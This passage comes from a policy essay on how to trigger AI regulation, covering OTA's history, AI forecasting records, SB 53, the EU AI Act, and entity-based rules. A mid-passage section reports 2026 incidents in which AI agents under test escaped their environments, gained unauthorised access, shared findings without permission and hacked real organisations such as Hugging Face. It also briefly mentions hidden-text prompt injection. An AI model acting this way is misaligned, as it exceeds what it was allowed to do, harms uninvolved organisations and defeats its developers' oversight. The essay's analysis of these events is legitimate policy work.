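*Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) involved less guesswork, because most of the technology it covered was already on sale. The main American wiretapping law dated from 1968, when surveillance mostly meant telephone taps and hidden microphones. OTA surveyed federal agencies, and 35 of the 142 units that replied were using newer methods or planned to. Six were monitoring or intercepting email, or planned to.

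OTA then identified five stages at which somebody could intercept an email: in the sender's files, on the network, in the recipient's mailbox, as a printed copy and in the email company's records. The law gave little or no protection at most of them. One option OTA gave Congress was to protect email at every stage as strongly as a first-class letter.

In October 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended the wiretapping law to email and other data. IP Mall, a legal archive, includes OTA's report in the act's legislative history. But the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)* shows that members had introduced the first bills on 19 September 1985, shortly before the report came out. The House subcommittee that held hearings on the bill had also requested the report. OTA therefore gave useful help to legislators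 who already wanted to act, but it did not alert them to the danger.

The act also gave email less protection than OTA's option would have. Police needed a warrant for messages that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but they could get older ones with a subpoena. This seemed reasonable when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail. Once people began leaving years of correspondence on companies' servers, police could get most of it with a subpoena. A civil liberties lawyer points out in ITPro's *What is the Electronic Communications and Privacy Act* that online companies now store exponentially more personal material than they did in 1986. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age.

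OTA had identified the provider's files as a weak point, so the mistake was mainly the legislators'. They wrote a fixed number into law, assuming people would keep using email as they did in 1986.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and OTA was an easy cut. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that the objections to OTA closely resembled those raised before the office existed.

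The main complaint was that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the cut, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but thought that GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities could take over. Another complaint was that its reports often arrived after Congress had already decided.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, mostly because it doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied many years later that they had simply seen it wouldn't work as claimed. Holt was probably right, since nobody ever built the shield Reagan had described. But neither being right nor having a balanced board protected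 OTA. An office that forecasts dangerous AI abilities would face similar attacks from people with money or policies at stake.

OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

### What replaced it

GAO gradually took over some of the work, starting with a 2002 study of biometric checks at borders. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments and set up a larger science team, which it hoped to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has never passed a law giving GAO this job. But GAO's auditing makes it much harder to abolish than a small office that only does assessments.

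European parliaments have organised technology assessment in several ways. French legislators carry out assessments themselves, with expert help, while the German parliament has a research institute run its office. The British parliament's office is best known for four-page briefings, which suit busy politicians better than an 18-month study but can't go into as much depth. The Danish Board of Technology became known for consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens question experts and write their own conclusions. These conferences address a common criticism of OTA, that its experts made value judgements while appearing neutral, but they don't make anyone better at predicting what a technology will do.

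In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson writes that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely guided collective decisions about risks in advance. In his view, assessors have moved on to easier questions or ended up following procedures for their own sake. He blames this largely on the mismatch between a technology's benefits, which are usually concrete, immediate and private, and its harms, which are usually delayed and spread across many people.

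This fits the genetics study quite well and the email study less well. But Parson makes the point in a single sentence and supports it with two works on environmental law and regulation, not OTA, so it is more an informed judgement than a finding.

David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed "real-time technology assessment" as an alternative in 2002. They wanted social scientists to work alongside researchers while a technology was still taking shape, instead of sending a report to legislators afterwards. The social scientists would study similar past technologies, map current research, follow public opinion and discuss likely effects with the researchers. Guston later developed this into "anticipatory governance", preparing for several plausible futures instead of relying on one. From 2005, a federally funded centre at Arizona State University tried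 the approach on nanotechnology.

The approach deals with Collingridge's objection to prediction better than OTA did, because it can influence choices that are still easy to change. But it relies on researchers letting outsiders in and listening to them, which a private AI developer can refuse to do.

### Assessors with laboratories

Britain and the United States announced new AI assessment bodies in November 2023, this time with technical staff who could run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of a government department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also renamed in 2025, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

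The two institutes can run experiments but can't demand information, which is almost the reverse of OTA's position. Their governments gave them no legal right to inspect private models, so testing before release has depended on agreements with developers, who can limit how much time and information the testers get. The institutes don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, as the American centre did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release, and unlike the European Commission, neither can demand access to a model.

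Both institutes also answer to ministers rather than to a board drawn from rival parties, so a new government can change their priorities quickly. Their new names in 2025 signalled a move away from broad talk of safety towards security and, in the American case, innovation.

The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the old OTA model. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts review published research on AI's abilities and risks, and like OTA they don't recommend policies. They have no laboratory and no power to obtain companies' unpublished results. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between because a yearly report was too slow for the subject.

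### How much evidence is enough

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early, limited evidence, their rules may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may gain a dangerous ability before they have prepared for it. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues worry mainly that abilities could appear suddenly, whereas Collingridge worried about people coming to depend on a technology.

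In a 2025 *Science* article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also produce more of it. They proposed encouraging tests before release, requiring developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and legally protecting independent researchers who look for flaws.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worried about how people use the phrase "evidence-based policy". They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also favours action on risks that are easy to measure over those that are new or that only the companies can study. They therefore argued that a government's first goal should be to learn about the risks, and listed 15 regulatory goals that would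 help.

The two groups largely agree on what to do first. Both want developers to disclose more and outsiders to be able to check it, and neither treats missing evidence as proof that a model is safe. Burdensome requirements, such as blocking a release, are harder to settle. Casper et al. are right that a company shouldn't benefit from withholding evidence. But secrecy only partly explains why the evidence is weak, because some harms haven't happened yet, and disclosure can't show how often criminals would use an ability that models don't have.

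### How well people have forecast AI

Governments need forecasts to regulate abilities that don't exist yet. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too low. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

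Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts, from a survey taken around the start of 2025. The table shows results from both.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025; survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025; survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
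| FrontierMath, end of 2026; Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026; Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026; most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026; superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
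| AI solves a famous open maths problem; median of AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

On FrontierMath, survey respondents expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd, writing months later, expected for the end of 2026, and Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel. A legislature that asked for expert forecasts in 2025 could therefore have got very different answers depending on whom it asked. The survey's largest error is also the result that matters most for a capability-triggered rule. Its median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low.

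Many of these misses happened because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters in early 2025 couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often assumed something between the old trend and the new one, and says his forecasts improved once he stopped doing so. If progress slows, people who have learned to expect the faster trend will guess too high, so these misses don't prove that forecasts of AI will always be too low.

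Forecasts about the economy were also much more accurate than those about AI abilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. A model's mathematics score is a poor predictor of such effects.

### What this means for waiting and for thresholds

Waiting is riskier if abilities arrive sooner than expected. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath reached 97 percent only in 2030, but models reached 94 percent more than three years early. If that ability had been dangerous, a legislature planning to finish its rules by 2030 would have been badly late. SB 1047's supporters forecast rather better. They warned in 2024 that dangerous abilities might be a couple of years away, and by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't rule them out.

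But getting the timing roughly right didn't make 10^26 FLOP the right threshold. Developers also improved their models in ways that training compute measures poorly. A forecast can justify starting to test models even if it doesn't support putting a particular number in a statute.

Regulators can misjudge how soon models will reach a threshold based on test scores, a problem Todd learned about from his own mistakes. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test doubles every six months and has just risen from 8 to 16 percent. A regulator who expects another eight points every six months will think a threshold of 50 percent is just over two years away. If the doubling continues, models will pass it in about ten months. Growth has to slow as scores approach 100 percent, but by then the regulator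 will have lost most of the time for preparation.

Forecasts may improve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. But legislators often need answers to conditional questions, such as how much less likely a cyberattack would be if developers had to test their models first. Alexander says researchers still have to test AI systems on conditional forecasts.

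## Harms that arise before or outside a regulated use

The main argument for capability triggers is that a model can do serious harm when nobody is using it for hiring, lending or any other purpose that a use-based rule lists. It has four steps:

1. A model can cause serious harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use, or in the hands of someone who ignores the rules.
2. Duties on deployers do little to prevent this harm.
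3. The developer can prevent some of it by acting earlier.
4. A model's capabilities, or a proxy for them, show which developers need to act.

The harm could arise in at least five ways:

- accidents while the developer trains or tests the model;
- internal deployment by the developer;
- theft of the model's parameters, also called its weights;
- misuse by people who are already breaking the law;
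- open release of the weights, which nobody can undo.

Other laws still apply in these cases. Breaking into a computer is a crime almost everywhere, and the victim of a careless test could sue. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the threat of prosecution does little to prevent accidents.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think a new ability has little effect until companies build products around it and organisations change how they work, which takes years. Organisations also test software on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail those tests, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

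On misuse, they share Anderljung and colleagues' doubts about safeguards inside the model, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. The best defences are therefore "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for policies such as licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing weights. They expect these policies to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and to leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect all of them. They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit damage whatever its source. Like Collingridge, they distrust calculations that depend on a probability of disaster.

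They support some duties on developers, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. They say an intervention needs special justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer or bypasses normal lawmaking.

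### The test accidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

The test measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these 198 looked for answers elsewhere. They shared discoveries without permission, reached the internet and got into other companies' computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to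 parts of OpenAI's network. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring required more.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded some models in training for getting around restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

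After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the models were attempting hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had contacted by the time of publication had not noticed the break-ins.

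The three models behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents aren't an experiment. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. That description is reasonable for the missing barrier to the internet, but less so for the model that continued after identifying its target as real.

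Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A company that tests on this scale can therefore expect accidents even if nearly every run goes well. The rate was much higher in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, which found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext on 4 August. Some of the activity was aimed at real people and organisations. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

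These accidents leave little doubt that models can do harm before anyone deploys them, although the known damage was modest. They also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual trust, which assumes that people decide what a system can reach. OpenAI's agents got access nobody had given them, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to shut down the behaviour. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned a boat-racing program that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. They expected agents trained in this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI uses the same example to explain the tendency that led its agents to Hugging Face.

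Their objection to burdening innocent companies doesn't apply to testing accidents either, because the developer causes the accident and is best placed to prevent it. The case for imposing duties before release is much stronger here than the case for waiting until somebody uses the model.

It is less clear that a capability should trigger those duties. Anthropic's models used only basic hacking techniques, so a less capable model might have done the same. A legislature could instead regulate the activity by requiring anyone who runs automated hacking tests to keep them away from real systems. This rule would also apply to the UK institute and small testing firms. But it would miss OpenAI's training runs in May and June, when agents first got around their restrictions, some of them while doing ordinary programming tasks such as recreating a piece of software. To cover training too, legislators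 would need a way to identify the models that can escape, and capability is the obvious one.

A capability rule can also make such accidents more likely if it requires tests without requiring secure places to run them. Developers often remove safeguards for a test to see everything a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. If so, the tested models were more dangerous during testing than they would have been after release. SB 1047 would at least have required security measures before training began.

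The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further, arguing that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build. The 2026 accidents support its claim that testing before release can come too late, but they don't show how a government could have identified OpenAI's research model as too dangerous before the company trained it.

### Does EU law cover a model in testing?

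The EU has a capability trigger, but it may not apply to these accidents. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models before they are placed on the market or put into service (MLex, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters seem not to have considered a test that was meant to stay in a sealed environment but reached the real world by mistake.

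The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. The office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies' models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

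*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

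Some lawyers disagree because they think the research exemption covers testing. The Commission told MLex that it would judge each incident separately, and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing the model on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law needs updating if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers claim. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out.

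The Commission's reading would make the Act more useful, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", especially for a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The companies would have a weaker claim to the exemption if they had been testing a model already on sale. Whatever the courts decide, a capability trigger doesn't help with testing accidents if its duties start only at release.

### Internal deployment and the cryptography findings

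A use-based rule applies to a developer's use of its own model only if the rule lists the purpose, such as ranking the company's job applicants. These rules rarely list research, even though a model could do research that helps attackers.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The problem lies in the mathematics behind these methods, so the weaknesses had always existed, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The new American "post-quantum" standards are unaffected because they use different mathematics.

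The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. In July, Anthropic had published two earlier results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but neither affected any system in use.

In this case, a dangerous ability appeared before there was a product or a customer. If somebody had stolen the findings, a bank's compliance with rules about lending software would have made no difference. The companies seem to have behaved responsibly, but they don't mention any legal duty to report what they found in their statement. Another developer might have published the results for prestige or told nobody. A duty to report such findings would be a small burden and would also bind less careful companies.

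But reporting doesn't fix the cryptography. Banks, governments and software companies have to replace it themselves, and other researchers may find the same weaknesses in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about where most of the defence has to happen. Supporters of capability triggers have the better case on internal deployment, because outsiders can't prepare for an ability that only the developer knows about.

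### Stolen models

There is less evidence about theft. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic was investigating the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), and a source said the group hadn't used the model for hacking. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights.

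Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly treat the theft of model weights as one of the shocks that a resilient society should be ready for, but that isn't a reason to guard the weights poorly. A duty to protect weights doesn't stop a company from selling its model or anyone else from using it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections to nonproliferation don't apply. The protection also has to be in place before release, and it would be wasteful for every small developer to guard its models against foreign intelligence services, so capability is a good trigger for the duty. The duty will matter less if rivals can build a similar model within months, because thieves will have less reason to steal one.

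### Misuse and the count of software flaws

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying operation that used Claude to automate much of its hacking. Qasim (2025) writes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers targeted government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them. A duty to write an impact assessment would not have deterred the attackers.

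Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that Claude's safeguards did not stop these attackers from using it. But a developer can see more than their phishing example suggests. The model may lack the context to judge a single request, but the company hosting it can review all of an account's requests and close the account. The company can't do this for a copy that someone runs elsewhere.

Figures on software flaws offer some evidence about the wider effect. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 flaws had already been recorded that year. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

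AI has made flaws far easier to find, but attackers have made no known use of about 98.6 percent of those on record. Many people who use AI to find flaws are trying to fix them. Both facts support the claim that capability is not the same as harm.

But 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws. The same share of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000, would have meant fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws at least doubled. If the additional flaws had all been too minor for attackers to bother with, the share would have fallen by about half.

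The figure also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw in hospital software can do more harm than a hundred in obscure programs. It leaves out attacks that nobody has detected and flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November. Developers restricted access to some of their strongest hacking models during 2026, so the figure can't show what would have happened with unrestricted access.

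On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor still make the better case, which is that most of the effort should go into repairing the flaws attackers exploit. A repaired flaw stays repaired whatever model an attacker uses, if any. Safeguards on the strongest models also help as long as attackers have no comparable model.

### Buying time

Open release is the hardest route to govern because both sides of the debate are partly right. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks that today's dangerous abilities will eventually reach models that run on ordinary computers unless somebody intervenes. But a rule in one country can't stop developers elsewhere from releasing models, and Leicht notes that the leading open models are Chinese. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the strongest models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones.

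Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes a compromise in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that a government can't restrict an AI capability permanently, because what needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. But the delay before a capability becomes widely available gives society an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could strengthen their networks, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

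On this view, a capability trigger is meant to give warning and some delay. Toner would gain more time through better forecasts of specific dangers and limited restrictions on new models. Kapoor and Narayanan nearly agree. They say voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time, but they think the defences themselves should be the priority.

Developers have begun to work in this way. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a letter urging people to use a "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

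The delay is useful only if defenders can use it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, got access to Astra within about a week of its release, but got access to Mythos only five months after Anthropic announced it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that open models take nine months to match a new hacking ability, and that defenders need six months with the new model to find and repair the worst flaws. If defenders wait five months for access, attackers will have the ability for two months before the repairs are finished. If they wait a week, they will finish with more than two months to spare. A restriction that also delays defenders' access can therefore use up the time it was meant to provide.

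Temporary restrictions may also become permanent. Leicht expects the American government to keep adding controls, each in response to a real danger, until officials decide in secret who can use the best models. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use the software. The government later dropped most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A restriction meant to buy time should have an end date, or at least a date when officials must justify keeping it.

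Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together. A new technique could also make already published models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience of that problem. This limits how far her argument applies to the accidents at OpenAI, where the developer needed to contain its model from the start.

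For open release, a capability trigger is justified when a test shows a specific danger, people can do something about it, and a delay of a few months would make a real difference. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, because a restriction would keep useful models from defenders and researchers while attackers waited for the next model.

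## Rules that apply to the developer

Entity-based rules apply to a company because of facts about it, such as its research spending or revenue, regardless of what its models can do or how people use them. Such rules suit problems like the testing accidents of 2026, which had as much to do with missed warnings and poor communication at OpenAI and Anthropic as with their models' capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for rules that apply to the developer. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person, so work on an insurer's claims software wouldn't count. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they say a legislature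 could count spending on compute alone.

### Why regulate the company?

The group of leading AI companies changes more slowly than the models they build. Between 2024 and 2025, reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability, but the main developers were mostly the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators, who are mostly generalists, can follow companies' budgets more easily than their training methods. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how quickly spending changes, and a fixed dollar threshold will cover more companies if AI investment keeps growing.

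Many risks have little to do with any one model. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded training method from a company and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee who wasn't properly vetted could sabotage the company's safety systems. Rules about how a developer tests and releases its models wouldn't prevent either.

Several models can be dangerous together even if each seems safe enough alone. If a developer has a very capable AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished pathogen data, the agent could get that knowledge from the weaker model. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also do more damage than one large model, even though training each one took too little compute to reach a legal threshold. This worry is fairly realistic, because OpenAI's agents shared discoveries with one another during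 the 2026 tests.

A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so requiring a report for every small change would be absurd. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. These reports would cover a research model the company never meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

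Most of these arguments are about duties, though, and a legislature could attach the same duties to a compute threshold. The main argument for using spending as the trigger is that it will stay a good guide for longer than compute would.

### Banks and drugs

American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, but many of their rules for banks and insurers depend on the size or type of company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the difference makes sense. A drug takes years to develop, and once the pills are in a pharmacy, the manufacturer usually can't make them more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

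Supporters of rules for developers think frontier AI is like banking. A company can change its chatbot every week, and attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, so a test before release can't show that the system will stay safe. For example, someone might hide text on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing a user's private information. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the same system, one successful attack could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities.

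This comparison works well for models that developers run on their own computers, but badly for open models. Developers can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded, whereas a drug company can recall its pills.

A bank's size is also a better guide to danger than a developer's research spending, because a bank with more assets is likely to do more damage if it collapses. Even in banking, the threshold can be in the wrong place. Bommasani and colleagues note that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion a few months before it failed in 2023, and the government still had to step in to protect its depositors.

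Some people would borrow more from finance. Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the executive branch in 2026, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

### SB 53 and its revenue test

California has adopted part of this approach. Its 2025 law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as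 reporting serious incidents.

The compute test identifies companies doing the relevant work. The revenue test identifies those that can afford the paperwork and isn't meant to measure danger. It is aimed at "well-resourced" developers, according to the statute as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

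They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department has to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can check. A definition based on revenue meets all three criteria fairly well.

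*More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill passed, objects that the revenue test has no connection to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. But the compute test removes most of this problem. SB 53 would cover a hospital system only if it also trained a model above the compute threshold, and the essay predicts that such companies will license models instead.

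The essay's better objection is that a dangerous model is no safer because a small start-up trained it. The legislature partly accepted this, acknowledging in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The pair of tests also leaves out well-funded companies that aren't selling anything yet. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model above the threshold and uses it only for its own research. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer, so it wouldn't have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. A test based on research spending would cover this start-up.

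New York came closer to a spending test with the version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, as Gluck (2025) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, and exempted universities doing academic research. New York dropped this spending test too when it adopted California's wording in March 2026, according to Maldonado. Matching definitions are convenient for companies, but the change made it easier for a start-up with no revenue to avoid the strictest duties.

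### Who would escape

The table applies the $1 billion spending test and SB 53's tests to five invented companies.

| Company | $1 billion research test | SB 53's strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| Established developer with $5 billion of research, $10 billion of revenue and a model above 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $2 billion of research, no revenue and a model above 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
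| Developer with $3 billion of research, $1 billion of revenue and many models, all below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| Small developer with $100 million of research and a dangerous model below 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion of revenue that spends $20 million adapting a licensed model | Not covered | Not covered |

The most serious problem with these rules is that they can miss small developers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that tests based on general facts about a company, such as its number of employees, can miss important developers like the Chinese company DeepSeek and catch huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on spending on AI research avoids catching those huge companies, but it can still miss a company that builds capable models cheaply.

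Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they don't have "any very good answer" for the rest. Restricting who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they would invest heavily in protecting infrastructure. They still want special rules for the biggest developers because they expect some new dangers to appear there first. That is reasonable for dangers nobody has identified yet. But with a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, a small company that reaches the same ability two years later is a problem too.

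Foreign companies are hard to regulate, whatever trigger a law uses. SB 53 isn't explicitly limited to Californian companies, Gluck notes, but a foreign developer that only posts a model online may have no staff or property in the state. A spending test makes this harder because American testers can download the model and measure its capabilities, but they can't inspect the developer's accounts.

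Open models create a similar gap domestically. Suppose a stranger downloads a covered company's model and spends $10,000 removing its safeguards, which is far too little to meet a spending test. The stranger probably would not become a frontier developer under SB 53 either, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used", and the stranger used very little. *More on SB 53* also concludes that they would not. The answer is less obvious than under a spending test, however, because SB 53's compute count includes the original training run as well as later changes. One reader of the essay suggested that someone who modifies a frontier model might therefore become a frontier developer.

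The essay also warns that the original company might have to update its published report whenever someone else substantially changed its model. This seems unlikely because the duty arises when a developer deploys a model, but legislators could easily have ruled it out.

### What counts as AI spending

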